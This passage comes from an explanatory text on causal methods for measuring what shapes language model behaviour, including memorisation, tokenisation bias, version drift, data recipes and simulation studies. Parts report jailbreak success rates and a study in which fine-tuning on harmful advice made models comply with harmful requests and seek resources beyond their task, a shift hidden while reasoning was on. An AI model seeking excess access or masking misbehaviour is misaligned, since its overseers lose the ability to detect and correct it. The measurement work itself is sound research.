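A single training set also contains useful variation, because some facts appear in it thousands of times and others hardly at all. Elazar, Kassner and colleagues (2022), in *Measuring Causal Effects of Data Statistics on Language Model's 'Factual' Predictions*, used this variation to study models such as BERT, an early language model that fills in missing words. A model might complete "Barack Obama was born in ___" with "Chicago" simply because the two names often appear in the same sentence. Testing this directly would require changing how often they appear together and retraining the model.

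The researchers instead wrote down their assumptions as a causal graph, in which an arrow runs from each variable to those it directly influences. A subject, a relation and an object (Paris, capital of, France) determine whether a statement is a fact. The facts influence how often a subject and an object appear together in text. The relation determines the available phrasings, such as "X is the capital of Y". The fact, the phrasing and the co-occurrence count influence which sentences appear in the training data, and the training data shape the model. The fact and the phrasing also determine the question that the model answers.

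In this graph, the fact and the phrasing are confounders for the effect of reading a particular sentence, because they influence both whether the sentence is in the training data and which question the model has to answer. If Z stands for the confounders, the *backdoor formula* removes their influence:

P(Y | do(X)) = Σ P(Y | X, Z = z) × P(Z = z), summed over all values z

The notation do(X) means that someone sets X rather than observing it. The same calculation gave the right answer for the invented company's log in the first section, where X was the instruction and Z was the task's difficulty. For the effect of an exact sentence, Z consists of the fact, the phrasing and the co-occurrence count. To estimate the effect of co-occurrence itself, Elazar and colleagues adjusted for the count in five bands and matched the term that appeared most often with each subject to the term that appeared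 second most often.

One of their examples is "Safari is a product of ___", which the model completes with "Apple". "Safari" appears with "Apple" in 269 sentences and with "Google" in 256. The researchers also used prompts such as "Safari was sold to ___", where the word that appears most often with "Safari" should not be the answer. The estimated effect is essentially how much more often the model answers with the word that most frequently appears with the subject than with the second most frequent.

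For the smaller version of BERT, this effect was 18.5 percentage points. The effect for the object that appeared most often with a phrasing, whatever the subject, was 12.4 points, and the effect of having seen the exact sentence was 3.0. Across 25 versions of BERT that differed only in their random seeds and data order, the first effect averaged 17.8 points, with a standard deviation of 0.6. The results were different for a version of RoBERTa, a related model, that the researchers trained themselves. Its effect was only 5.8 points for the object that appeared most often with the subject, and 16.6 for the object that appeared most often with the phrasing.

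The researchers ran two kinds of control. A model that always gave the correct answer would have shown an effect of only 0.2 points for the subject's usual companion, so correct answers alone cannot explain BERT's 18.5. Models with random weights showed effects close to zero on this measure. That rules out some faults in how the test was built, but not hidden confounders in the training data. If BERT had learned its answers from some other feature of the text that correlates with co-occurrence, a model with random weights would still show no effect, because it hasn't learned that feature either.

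Elazar and colleagues call the assumption that they measured every important confounder strong and untestable, and they leave analyzing how it might fail to future work. Even a measured confounder can bias the estimate if the adjustment is too coarse. "Paris" appears with "France" in 31,535 sentences and with "Germany" in 3,042, but both pairs fall in the top band of "more than 1,000", so the comparison treats them as equally frequent.

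### Using the random order of the training data

Developers usually shuffle the training data before a model sees it, so chance decides which texts the model has seen by a given point. *Causal Estimation of Memorisation Profiles* (Lesci, Meister and colleagues, 2024) uses this randomness to measure memorisation, which it defines as how much training on a text changes the model's ability to predict that text.

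Suppose that training used a group of texts at step g. Let Y_c(g) be the log-probability that the model assigns to one of them at a later checkpoint c (a saved copy of the model), and let Y_c(∞) be the log-probability it would have assigned if training had never used that text. With G for the step at which training actually used a text, the average effect is

τ(g, c) = E[Y_c(g) − Y_c(∞) | G = g].

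The first term is observable. The second is not, because the model did train on these texts. To fill the gap, the researchers use held-out texts that the model never trained on, for which G = ∞. A model gets better at predicting these too, as it learns the language in general. The *parallel-trends* assumption is that, without training on them, the texts in group g would have improved by the same average amount as the held-out texts:

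E[Y_c(∞) − Y_{g−1}(∞) | G = g] = E[Y_c(∞) − Y_{g−1}(∞) | G = ∞]

Here g−1 is the checkpoint just before training used the group. Moving one term to the other side gives the missing quantity:

E[Y_c(∞) | G = g] = E[Y_{g−1}(∞) | G = g] + E[Y_c(∞) − Y_{g−1}(∞) | G = ∞]

The last term is the improvement on held-out texts, which is observable. The term before it becomes observable if training on a text has no effect before it happens, an assumption called *no anticipation*. At checkpoint g−1, the model's performance on the group is then the same as if it were never going to train on it. Substituting into the definition of τ gives

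τ(g, c) = (improvement on group g from g−1 to c) − (improvement on held-out texts from g−1 to c).

This is the *difference-in-differences* estimator. In an invented example, the group's average log-probability rises from −5,100 to −5,040 and the held-out texts' average rises from −5,150 to −5,120. The effect is 60 − 30 = 30. Comparing the two groups only at the end would give 80, because the held-out texts were already 50 points harder to predict.

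Random order supports parallel trends because it makes each group of training texts a random sample of the training set, so no group is systematically easier to learn or more closely related to what the model trains on next. If the held-out texts come from the same source, they should follow the same trend. A simple comparison at checkpoint c would then also be unbiased, but difference-in-differences remains unbiased even if the held-out texts are harder from the start, provided that they improve at the same rate. It is also more precise when a text's scores before and after are strongly correlated. With a correlation of 0.9 in both groups, its variance is a fifth of that of the simple comparison.

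The parallel-trends assumption could still fail if the developer removed duplicates from the training set but not from the held-out set. The model might then have trained on near-copies of some held-out texts. Its predictions of those texts would improve faster than its predictions of truly unseen ones, so the estimate of memorisation would be too low.

Lesci and colleagues applied the method to Pythia, a suite of eight models with 70 million to 12 billion parameters, all trained on the same data. Pythia's developers published checkpoints every 1,000 training steps, so the researchers treated all texts in each interval as if the model had seen them at once. They scored about 14,300 training texts and 2,000 held-out texts at every checkpoint of the first pass through the data.

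Larger models memorised more and retained it for longer. The immediate effect was strongest early in training, when the learning rate was high, but much of that memorisation faded. At the end of the first pass, memorisation was strongest for the most recent texts. The researchers suggest that developers put texts early in training if they want to use them without the model memorising them. The smallest model showed no lasting memorisation, but the pattern in the 410-million-parameter model predicted the pattern in the largest model well.

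The agreement between sizes is encouraging, but a flaw in the held-out set would affect all eight models in the same way. The researchers used published checkpoints and did not test their estimates by training models with and without chosen texts. Pythia's developers had earlier found that a text's position in training made no difference to memorisation. Lesci and colleagues suspect that their own result differs because the two studies used different measures and statistical methods.

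### A cutoff in the vocabulary

The same group found another useful comparison in the tokeniser, the program that splits text into the pieces a language model reads. A common type of tokeniser builds its vocabulary by adding one piece at a time until it reaches a chosen size, such as 32,000. If "hello" is in the vocabulary, the model reads it as one piece; otherwise it might read "he" and "llo". *Causal Estimation of Tokenisation Bias* (Lesci, Meister and colleagues, 2025) estimates how including a piece in the vocabulary changes the probability that the trained model gives to that piece's characters.

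Comparing all included pieces with all excluded ones would be misleading, because the procedure favours frequent pieces, and a model learns frequent words better anyway. But the limit of 32,000 is arbitrary, so the piece ranked 31,990 should be much like the piece ranked 32,010. A *regression discontinuity* design compares cases just on either side of such a cutoff K:

effect at K = (average outcome just inside the cutoff) − (average outcome just outside it)

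The assumption is that, apart from the effect of inclusion, the expected outcome changes smoothly with rank. It would fail if something else that affects the outcome also changed abruptly at rank K. Unlike the adjustment for co-occurrence, the design doesn't require listing every confounder.

Including a piece in the vocabulary raised the probability of its characters by up to 17 times in models with fewer than 100 million parameters, and by about 2.7 times in models with 850 million. The effect appeared with two methods of building the vocabulary and at every model size the researchers tried. These numbers apply only to pieces near the cutoff, and inclusion could matter more or less for very common words.

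Difference-in-differences and regression discontinuity work well here because each outcome belongs to a particular text or word, and others like it can serve as a comparison. They are harder to use for testing whether a set of training conversations made a model more sycophantic. Those conversations change the weights that produce all of the model's answers, so the run contains no unaffected answers to compare with.

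### Comparing released versions

For a broad behaviour such as refusing requests, researchers can compare a model before and after an update. Chen, Zaharia and Zou (2023), in *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?*, sent the same prompts to the March and June 2023 versions of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, the models behind ChatGPT. If Y_i is the outcome on prompt i, the estimated change over n prompts is

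Δ = (1/n) Σ [Y_i(June) − Y_i(March)].

Because OpenAI kept both versions available, the researchers could observe both outcomes for every prompt. Apart from randomness in the answers, Δ therefore measures the difference between the two services on these prompts. Attributing that difference to training also requires assuming that nothing else in the service changed, such as a default instruction or a separate safety filter. OpenAI did not disclose enough to check this assumption, or to distinguish the effects of one training change from those of another.

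GPT-4 answered 21% of 100 sensitive questions directly in March and 5% in June, while GPT-3.5's rate rose from 2% to 8%. With a popular jailbreak (a prompt designed to get around a model's refusals), GPT-4's answer rate fell from 78% to 31%. On questions from public opinion polls, its response rate fell from 97.6% to 22.1%. Chen and colleagues think OpenAI had probably added a stronger safety layer to GPT-4, but the comparison can't show whether the cause was further training or something outside the model.

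They also measured how much answers vary without an update. GPT-3.5's answers to 27% of the opinion questions changed between March and June. Two runs of the March version gave different answers to 2.8% of the questions, and two runs of the June version differed on 7.0%. Random variation therefore explains only a small part of the 27%.

The results that attracted the most attention were on mathematics and code, and they depended heavily on the test. In the first version of the study, the mathematics test asked the model whether each of 500 numbers was prime. Scientific American's *Yes, AI Models Can Get Worse over Time* reported that GPT-4's accuracy had fallen from 97.6% to 2.4%. A reply to the study, *Is GPT-4 getting worse over time?*, pointed out that all 500 numbers were prime. It also tested 500 composite numbers and found that the March version called nearly every number prime, while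 the June version called nearly every number composite. It argued that GPT-4 had changed its default guess and had not lost an ability.

Chen and colleagues then added 500 composite numbers to their own test. They also scored the code again after removing the extra text around it, because critics had replied that the test measured the code's format and not whether it worked.

| GPT-4 | March 2023 | June 2023 |
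|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on 500 primes | 97.6% | 2.4% |
| Accuracy on 500 primes and 500 composites | 84.0% | 51.1% |
| Code that passed the tests as written | 52% | 10% |
| Code that passed after removal of extra text | 52% | 70% |

Changing the scoring reverses the conclusion for code. GPT-4 had become better at solving the problems but worse at following the instruction to return only code. The second change matters to someone whose software runs the output directly.

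The revised mathematics test still shows a decline, which seems to conflict with the reply. The choice of composite numbers probably explains most of the discrepancy. If the March version still got 97.6% of the primes right, an overall accuracy of 84.0% means that it got about 70% of the composites right. Chen and colleagues drew their composites at random from 1,000 to 20,000, and roughly four-fifths of the composites in that range are divisible by 2, 3 or 5. The reply's test excluded all numbers with a factor below 30. A model that spots easy factors and otherwise guesses "prime" would do well on Chen and colleagues' composites and badly on the reply's, so the size of the decline depends on how many easily factored numbers the test contains.

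More recent work has tried to establish how small a change such comparisons can detect. Kaplan (2026), in *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*, gives the example of a misalignment rate rising from 0.4% to 0.9%. With 1,000 answers from each version, that would be 4 cases against 9, and an unchanged model would produce a gap at least that large about a quarter of the time. Kaplan also reviews earlier comparisons, including a 2026 study in which Kirgis and colleagues tested ChatGPT-5 twice, two months apart, under the same model name, and found that the balance between harmful and helpful behaviour in long conversations had reversed. None of the studies of deployed models in the review reported how small a change it could have detected.

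Kaplan first compared two sets of answers from the same unchanged model and found no difference, as expected. He then produced changes of known origin by fine-tuning two small open models on medical advice, varying the share of subtly harmful advice from none to all. The models trained only on correct advice showed how much fine-tuning itself changes behaviour. The tests included 35 harmful requests that a model should refuse and 30 questions about whether it would seek more resources or access than its task needed. Each question had six paraphrases, which the analysis treated as a single unit because answers to paraphrases tend to agree. The method reliably detected shifts of a few percentage points. Harmful advice made the models more willing to comply with harmful requests and to seek resources, and its effect was far larger than that of correct advice.

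One of the two models, Qwen3.5-9B, can reason before it answers. With reasoning on, its answers looked no different from those of a model trained on correct advice until the harmful share of the training data reached 90%. When Kaplan switched reasoning off, the same weights behaved steadily worse as the harmful share rose. A before-and-after comparison with reasoning on would have missed most of the effect of this training, which would first have appeared if an operator later turned reasoning off to save money.

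## Do such estimates agree with controlled training runs?

Occasionally, researchers have both an observational estimate of an effect and an experiment that measured the same effect. Economists call a comparison of the two a *within-study comparison*. If the experiment was sound, then

observational estimate − experimental estimate = bias of the observational estimator + sampling error in both estimates.

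The observational and experimental estimates must measure the same effect in the same population. Otherwise, a difference in what they measure will look like bias. Such comparisons are rare for language models because the training runs they require are too expensive. The method comes from research on job training, where economists have argued about one comparison for four decades.

### Job training in the 1970s

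The National Supported Work Demonstration, an American employment programme, randomly assigned people to job training or a control group. LaLonde (1986), in *Evaluating the Econometric Evaluations of Training Programs with Experimental Data*, tested whether economists could have estimated the effect of the training correctly without that control group. He replaced the controls with people from general population surveys and applied the standard regression methods of the time. Many of these methods did not reproduce the experimental result, and they did worse for men than for women. He warned policymakers that evaluations without an experiment "may contain large and unknown biases".

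Later methods have come much closer to the experimental result for the same programme. *A Python Library For Empirical Calibration* (2019) uses a smaller sample than LaLonde's, with 185 trainees and 260 randomised controls. The trainees earned $1,794 more in 1978 than the controls, with a 95% interval from $479 to $3,110. The paper then replaces the controls with 15,992 people from a national survey, weighted to resemble the trainees in characteristics such as age, education and earlier earnings. This gives an estimate of $1,713.

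The two estimates are only $81 apart, but the experiment was too imprecise to detect a moderate bias. An observational estimate of $800 or $2,800 would also have fallen inside the experiment's interval. The experimental result had also been public for decades, whereas LaLonde imagined an economist choosing a method without knowing it.

Economists have disagreed about what went wrong in the original comparison. Smith (2000) thought researchers had focused too much on the choice of estimator and too little on data quality. LaLonde's comparison groups came from different labour markets than the trainees, and adjusting for age and education cannot remove a difference in local wages. The choice of trainees also matters. *Sensitivity Analysis for Treatment Effects in Difference-in-Differences Models using Riesz Representation* (2025) describes how, in 2005, Smith and Todd tested a matching method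 on three versions of the sample, one limited to people from an early phase of the experiment. A review, *Comparing Experimental and Nonexperimental Methods* (2024), concludes that observational methods can sometimes reproduce the experimental result, and that economists now have better tools for judging when this is likely.

A regression across published language models has the problem Smith described, because developers, like local labour markets, differ in ways the data don't record.

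### Do newer models make better use of computing power?

The closest counterpart for language models concerns the confounding by calendar time that König and colleagues describe. Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt (2025), in *Training on the Test Task*, collected 56 base models with between 70 million and 70 billion parameters. They tested the models on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge, and GSM8K, a set of grade-school mathematics problems. They then fitted the regression

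A = α × max(0, log C − c) + θN + r + ε

A is a model's accuracy, and C is the amount of computation used to train it. Below a threshold c, models only guess, with accuracy r. N is 1 for models trained after November 2023 and 0 for older ones, and ε is noise. The coefficient θ is how much more accurate newer models are, on average, than older ones trained with the same amount of computation. The researchers grouped models by family when calculating standard errors.

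Newer models scored 7.3 percentage points higher on MMLU and 19.1 points higher on GSM8K. Better architecture could explain this, but from late 2023 developers' technical reports also began to mention practices that prepare a model for benchmark tasks, such as adding questions and answers to the pretraining data. The researchers call this *training on the test task*, which doesn't require the model to have seen any actual test questions.

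They could not remove this preparation from the newer models, so they gave it to every model. They fine-tuned all 56 models on about 100,000 questions from other multiple-choice tests for MMLU, and on about 600,000 mathematics problems for GSM8K, then refitted the regression. As a check, they compared copies of only the older models with and without this fine-tuning, then fine-tuned both sets of copies further.

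| Size of the gap in accuracy (percentage points) | MMLU | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|
| Newer against older models, as released | 7.3 | 19.1 |
| Newer against older models, after fine-tuning all of them | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Older models with fine-tuning against the same models without | 8.6 | 22.3 |
| The same two sets, after fine-tuning both further | 0.6 | 0.6 |

After the adjustment, newer models had almost no advantage. The last two rows show that fine-tuning can create a gap of about the observed size and that further fine-tuning can remove it. Before the adjustment, the Qwen 1.5 models looked clearly better than Llama 2, and the Pythia models did no better than guessing on either test. Afterwards, all three developers' models improved with computation in much the same way.

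Another experiment changed the test format rather than the models. Two other benchmarks, ARC and HellaSwag, are usually scored by taking the answer whose text the model assigns the highest probability. Newer models had almost no advantage under this scoring (gaps of 0.1 and 1.2 points). When the researchers presented the same questions in lettered multiple-choice format, the gaps grew to 12.0 and 11.4 points. When they scored MMLU by the probability of each answer's text, its gap shrank to 0.8 points. So on MMLU the newer models were mainly better at answering multiple-choice questions, and probably did not know much more than older models with the same amount of computation.

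After heavy fine-tuning, models trained with more computation still scored higher, and the regression fitted even better than before, so fine-tuning had not simply made all the models alike. But it could have hidden a real advantage of newer models, if further training gives older models the same advantage. For example, a newer model that had become better at arithmetic through well-chosen training data would lose its lead once every model had practised on 600,000 problems. König and colleagues object that the adjusted scores measure how well a model adapts to a task, whereas the original question was how pretraining affects ability.

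This also makes the study less direct than LaLonde's. He had an experimental estimate of the same effect, while here nobody trained a new model with and without the benchmark preparation. The study does show that an observer who credited the 19 points on GSM8K to better architecture would probably have been wrong about nearly all of them. The correction took a lot of computation, about 10,000 hours on a specialised chip. In the 2024 version of the paper, Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues add that suitable training data may not exist for many tasks.

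### Predicting the result of retraining

Data attribution methods estimate how much each training example contributed to a model's output. If a model flatters a user, for instance, such a method might rank the training conversations by how much they encouraged that answer. An attribution is a causal claim, because it implies that the output would have been different if the developer had left out the highest-ranked conversations. Researchers can test the claim by retraining the model without them.

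One family of methods uses *influence functions*, which calculate how a model's output would change if a training example counted slightly less, then extrapolate to removing the example altogether. According to König and colleagues, these estimates closely match the results of retraining for simple models such as linear and logistic regression. The approximation breaks down for frontier language models, whose training is partly random and can end in many different solutions.

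Retraining after the removal of a single example is a poor test for a large model, since a new random seed may change the output more than the missing example does. Researchers therefore remove many examples at once and summarise the results with the *linear datamodeling score*. For a given output, suppose that the attribution method assigns a score s_i to each training example i. The researchers draw random subsets S_1, …, S_m of the training set, each containing perhaps half of the examples. The predicted output for subset S_j is the sum of the scores of the examples in it:

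g(S_j) = Σ s_i, over all i in S_j

They then train a model on each subset and record its actual output f(S_j), such as the log-probability of the flattering answer. The linear datamodeling score is the rank correlation between the predictions g(S_1), …, g(S_m) and the actual outputs f(S_1), …, f(S_m), usually averaged over many outputs. If five retrained models rank 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 by actual output and 2, 1, 3, 5, 4 by predicted output, the score is 0.8. Random predictions would score about 0.

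Chance variation in training limits the score. If half of the variation in f came from random seeds rather than the choice of subset, even perfect predictions would correlate with the results at only about 0.7. Researchers can raise this limit by training several models on each subset and averaging their outputs, but this multiplies the compute needed.

A method can also score well and still be badly biased. If it predicted every change to be three times its true size, it would still rank the changes correctly and get a perfect score. Random halves of a training set are also all fairly similar, so a good score on them is little evidence that the method can predict the effect of a drastic change, such as removing every conversation in which a user asks for praise. A developer who wants to know the effect of that change should retrain a model without those conversations, even if the model is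 small.

Liu, Zhou and Wang (2026), in *Target-Independent Micro-Interventions for Predicting Training Response Across Language-Model Families*, tried to predict the effect of training on a whole set of abilities. They started from the idea that two models with equal scores may respond differently to the same further training. They gave copies of each model four short, standard training episodes and measured how each episode changed five abilities. They used these 20 changes to predict how the model would respond to other training. They developed the method on three model families, then finalized their predictions for two new families before looking at the results of the actual training runs.

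On the first new model, GLM-4-9B, the predictions had a mean squared error 72% to 78% lower than predictions from current scores alone. One version of the method also predicted the direction of change with a balanced accuracy of 75%, where guessing gives 50%. However, predictions from current scores reached only 37%, so they were a weak baseline. On science, the same version predicted the wrong direction for all 27 GLM checkpoints. This failure was visible because the researchers had fixed their predictions before seeing the results. Before testing the second family, they used their development data to choose a different version for science.

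### Small runs as a reference for large ones

Nearly all controlled training runs that outside researchers can afford are small. For example, Liu, Bertsch and colleagues used models with 460 million parameters to check their regression on code. Such a check helps only if small models respond to a training choice in roughly the same way as large ones.

In *DataDecide*, Magnusson, Tai and colleagues (2025) tested this for the choice of pretraining data. They trained 1,050 models, one for each combination of 25 data recipes, 14 model sizes and 3 random seeds. The recipes included well-known public text collections and variants of them, such as one collection without its code or with stricter filtering. The models ranged from 4 million to 1 billion parameters, and the number of training tokens grew in proportion to model size.

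The researchers ranked the recipes at a small size and asked how often this ranking identified the better of two recipes at 1 billion parameters. If y_A is recipe A's average score over three seeds at the largest size and ŷ_A is the prediction from small models, then

decision accuracy = share of pairs (A, B) for which ŷ_A − ŷ_B has the same sign as y_A − y_B.

The 25 recipes form 300 pairs. Comparing models with 150 million parameters correctly identified the better recipe in about 80% of these pairs, compared with 50% for guessing. Each of these models needs about 2% of the computation of a model with 1 billion parameters. The researchers also tried eight ways of fitting a scaling law to several small sizes and extrapolating, but none gave better decisions than ranking the recipes at one size with the same amount of computation.

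The result depended heavily on the benchmark and also on the measure used. For ARC Easy, a set of simple science questions, even tiny models were informative. For BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, only predictions from partly trained full-size models did better than guessing. A small model may fail nearly every programming problem, but the probability it assigns to the correct solution still differs between recipes. When such probabilities were the measure, runs that used 0.01% of the full computation predicted more than 80% of the decisions on several benchmarks, including two programming tests.

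Some of the apparent mistakes may be errors in the reference. For some recipes, scores at the largest size had a standard deviation of up to 2 points between seeds. With that much variation and three seeds per recipe, two recipes that truly differ by 1 point would be ranked in the wrong order about a quarter of the time. A study with one large run per recipe would rank them wrongly more often.

Decision accuracy is useful to a developer choosing a dataset, but it ignores the size of the effect. Small runs might correctly show that a recipe helps but be wrong about whether it helps by 1 point or 10. One billion parameters is also far below the size of a frontier model, and DataDecide can't show whether the rankings would stay the same if models were another hundred times larger.

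### When the ranking reverses

Li (2026), in *Do Post-Training Algorithms Actually Differ?*, warns about such extrapolation. Post-training is the further training that turns a base model into a useful assistant or improves it at a task. Li implemented 51 post-training algorithms in a single framework so that differences in code would not affect the comparison, but compared only eight of them across model sizes and only five at the largest size, 7 billion parameters.

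Three of those five show the pattern. Supervised fine-tuning trains a model to imitate given answers. DPO trains it on pairs of a better and a worse answer, and penalises it for moving too far from the original model. SimPO also uses pairs but has no such penalty. The table gives accuracy on GSM8K for models from the Qwen 2.5 family.

| Accuracy on GSM8K | 0.5 billion | 1.5 billion | 3 billion | 7 billion |
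|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before post-training | 19.6% | 31.2% | 10.7% | 75.8% |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 34.0% | 54.4% | 18.4% | 76.4% |
| DPO | 34.0% | 49.1% | 14.4% | 83.9% |
| SimPO | 26.1% | 38.7% | 6.9% | 85.8% |

SimPO is the worst of the three algorithms at every size up to 3 billion parameters but the best at 7 billion, so a developer who chose an algorithm based on the small runs would have rejected it.

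Li attributes the reversal to model size, but the training method also changed. At 7 billion parameters, Li trained only a small set of added weights (a method called LoRA) because full training would not fit on the available hardware. At 3 billion, the two methods gave similar results, which makes LoRA an unlikely explanation but does not rule it out. A software bug had also made runs with different seeds identical. After fixing it, Li repeated the runs only for the models with 1.5 and 3 billion parameters, so the variation between runs at 7 billion is unknown.

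The scoring explains much of the reversal. The main test gave credit only for answers in the required format, which is why the original 3-billion-parameter model scored 10.7% on it but 62.9% with a more flexible scorer. At 7 billion parameters, flexible scoring would raise supervised fine-tuning by 3.9 points to about 80.3% and lower SimPO by 4.9 points to about 80.9%, shrinking the gap from 9.4 points to 0.6. The SimPO model was apparently much better than the supervised fine-tuned model at formatting its answers, but hardly better at mathematics. The same kind of scoring problem affected the comparison of GPT-4's code between March and June 2023.

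Other results in the study suggest that an algorithm's measured effect depends at least as much on the test as on model size. At 1.5 billion parameters, the scores of five algorithms spanned 19.3 points on GSM8K, which supplied their training problems, but only 0.5 points on MATH, a harder set of mathematics problems. Li also trained 20 variants of DPO with five seeds each, and none was significantly better than the original after correction for the number of comparisons. The highest-scoring variant beat the original by 4.1 points (p = 0.013), which would have been significant if Li had tested only that variant.

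### A framework for the possible failures

The gap between old and new models, the small runs of DataDecide and the reversal in Li's study involve different kinds of error. König and colleagues sort such errors with a scheme from the social sciences. The target is always the effect of a change a on an outcome y for a particular training recipe ψ, written τ(a, y; ψ). A study produces an estimate β̂ of some statistical quantity β, such as a regression coefficient, and four conditions connect this estimate to the target:

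- *Statistical validity* requires that β̂ ≈ β, so that the data are plentiful enough and the form of the regression is right. A comparison of two algorithms with one seed each may fail here.
- *Internal validity* requires that β = τ, so that the quantity is a causal effect. The 19-point advantage of newer models on GSM8K failed as an estimate of the effect of better architecture.
- *External validity* requires that τ(a, y; ψ′) = τ(a, y; ψ), where ψ′ is the recipe that the researchers actually studied. The choice of SimPO on the basis of small models would be a failure of this kind if size really caused the reversal.
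- *Construct validity* requires that the change and the outcome in the study stand for the ones in the question: τ(a′, y; ψ) = τ(a, y; ψ) for a substitute change a′, and τ(a, y′; ψ) = τ(a, y; ψ) for a substitute outcome y′. A test of mathematics that mostly rewards formatting fails here.

Internal validity needs three assumptions besides exchangeability. *Positivity* means the data include every version of the change the researchers want to compare. *No interference* means changing one case does not affect the outcome of another. *Consistency* means the recorded outcome is the one that the recorded version of the change would produce.

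König and colleagues then ask which conditions are most at risk in each of the main ways of saving computation.

| Strategy | Example | What is most likely to go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Experiment on smaller models | DataDecide | External validity: large models may respond differently |
| Experiment with a cheaper change or outcome | Fine-tuning in place of pretraining | Construct validity: the experiment measures another effect |
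| Compare published models | Regression of scores on the share of code | Internal validity: hidden confounders and selective publication. Small samples and differences between families may also cause trouble |
| Compare parts of one training run | Memorisation of training texts | Internal validity: texts influence each other through shared weights. External validity: an average may not hold for a single text |
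| Replace the control group with theory | Influence functions | Internal validity, for the same reason. The mathematical approximation may add further errors |

Every strategy in the table has at least one risk, and a study that combines two of them, like the one by Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues, has the risks of both.

Some developers test many private variants of a model on a benchmark and publish only the best score, which can bias observational estimates. If the scores of ten equally good variants had a standard deviation of 2 points, the best would be about 3 points above the average. A regression across published models would attribute those 3 points to whatever else that developer did differently.

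The second row of the table applies to much of the research on privacy. To measure how much private text a model reveals, researchers often fine-tune it on that text several times. In pretraining, a model typically sees a text once and may soon forget it, so these experiments tend to overestimate how much leaks. The same doubt applies to Kaplan's fine-tuning on bad medical advice, since that advice might have a different effect if it were scattered through a pretraining set.

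How well small training runs predict the results of larger ones depends on the outcome. König and colleagues cite a developer that accurately predicted the performance of a model with 67 billion parameters from runs with a thousandth of the computation. Predictions of pretraining loss are often this accurate, but predictions of benchmark scores have a mixed record. Several studies found that a scaling law stopped working when the mix of training data changed, and another found that small runs no longer showed which data was best once other training settings changed. Small runs also cannot predict a behaviour that appears only above a certain model size. A model with 150 million parameters could not carry out the office tasks in *Propensity Inference*, so its rate of unsanctioned actions there could not be used to predict a larger model's. Checking whether a result carries over to larger models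 requires training at least a few of them.

In some cases, a developer can get a randomised experiment from a single large run by planting texts in it. König and colleagues describe privacy audits in which specially written texts, called *canaries*, are randomly included in or left out of the training data. An auditor then uses the finished model to guess which canaries were included. If the model revealed nothing about them, the number of correct guesses would follow the same distribution as the number of heads in coin tosses. With 1,000 canaries, that means about 500 correct guesses and rarely more than 530, so 600 would be clear evidence of a leak. Random selection prevents confounding, although training on one canary may still affect how the model responds to another. The canaries also change the model under study, and in one version they lowered its accuracy by up to 5%.

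## How does a simulator with known ground truth reveal bias?

The auditor in the canary experiment can score each guess because they kept a list of the planted texts. A simulator extends this idea to a whole dataset. A researcher writes a program that generates tasks, assigns the intervention to some of them, and simulates the model's behaviour with an effect of a chosen size. The researcher then runs the analysis they would use on real records and compares the estimate with the chosen effect. This requires no language model or training runs, so repeating it thousands of times takes little compute. The repetition is needed because bias and coverage describe how an estimator performs over many datasets.

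### The procedure

Morris and colleagues, in *Using simulation studies to evaluate statistical methods*, advise researchers to plan such a test as carefully as a laboratory experiment. For a study of model behaviour, the steps are:

1. State the effect to recover, including its scale and the population of cases.
2. Write four rules. The context rule draws the features of each task, such as its difficulty. The assignment rule decides whether the task gets the intervention. The behaviour rule gives the probability that the model misbehaves. The labelling rule turns the behaviour into what the judge records.
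3. Use the rules to generate many datasets, each the size of the real one.
4. Run the planned analysis, unchanged, on every dataset.
5. Compare the results with the known effect.
6. Report how much the comparison itself could vary by chance.

The first step needs care with odds ratios, because the pooled odds ratio and the odds ratio within each environment have different true values. A researcher who compares both estimates with the same true value will find a bias that isn't there. Sometimes the true value isn't written in the program, and the researcher has to run the simulator as an experiment to find it. *Investigating the causal effects of multiple treatments using longitudinal data* (2024) did this with a large simulated trial, in which the program assigned every patient's treatment regardless of their earlier outcomes.

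"Unchanged" in the fourth step includes the analyst's judgement calls. *Propensity Inference* discarded sampling chains that fitted worse, so a fair test of its method would discard chains by the same rule. The analysis also mustn't use anything that the real log lacks. Morris and colleagues list confusing the information available to the simulator with the information available to the estimator as a common mistake. They add that an analysis often fails on unusual datasets, so leaving those out can make a method look better than it is.

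Write θ for the true effect, θ̂ᵢ for the estimate from dataset i, and n for the number of datasets. The usual measures are:

- bias = (1/n) Σ θ̂ᵢ − θ
- root-mean-square error (RMSE) = √[(1/n) Σ (θ̂ᵢ − θ)²]
- coverage = the share of the n intervals that contain θ
- false-positive rate = the share of datasets in which the analysis reports an effect when θ is 0
- power = the share in which it reports an effect when θ is not 0

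The square of the RMSE is the squared bias plus the variance of the estimates. A slightly biased estimator with low variance can therefore have a lower RMSE than a less biased but more variable one in small datasets, and a higher RMSE in large datasets, where the variances have shrunk but the bias remains.

These measures are estimates. If the true coverage is C, the standard error of the measured coverage is √[C(1 − C)/n], where n is the number of simulated datasets. For 95% coverage and 1,000 datasets, this is √(0.95 × 0.05/1,000) = 0.0069, or about 0.7 percentage points. *Information Set Emulation* (2026) reports the same figure for its simulations of patient records. With this standard error, a measured coverage of 94% is compatible with a true coverage of 95%, but 92% is not.

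Simulation error can determine whether a method passes. *When Can You Trust Your Synthetic Users?* (2026) tested seven estimators for panels of simulated consumers. One had almost no bias, but its 95% intervals covered the true value only 93.9% of the time. Allowing for simulation error gave a range of 92.8% to 94.9%, which excludes 95%, and the paper counted this as a failure. With only 100 datasets, the range would have been about 87% to 97%, and the fault would have gone unnoticed. Morris and colleagues reviewed 100 medical articles with simulation studies and found that 93 did not mention simulation error.

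### The company's log as a simulator

The invented log from the first section needs only a few lines of code. Let U be 1 for a hard task and 0 for an easy one, and let T be 1 if the prompt says "act independently". Half of the tasks are hard. The teams add the instruction to 90% of hard tasks and 10% of easy ones, and the judge makes no mistakes. The behaviour rule is

P(Y = 1) = 0.05 + 0.05T + 0.20U

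so the true effect is 0.05 on every task. Suppose the analyst has no record of difficulty and compares the two groups directly. Their average outcomes are

E[Y | T = 1] = 0.05 + 0.05 + 0.20 × P(U = 1 | T = 1)

E[Y | T = 0] = 0.05 + 0.20 × P(U = 1 | T = 0)

Subtracting the second from the first gives

0.05 + 0.20 × [P(U = 1 | T = 1) − P(U = 1 | T = 0)].

The 0.05 is the true effect and the rest is bias. This is the *omitted-variable formula*:

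bias = (effect of U on the outcome) × (difference in U between the groups) = 0.20 × (0.9 − 0.1) = 0.16

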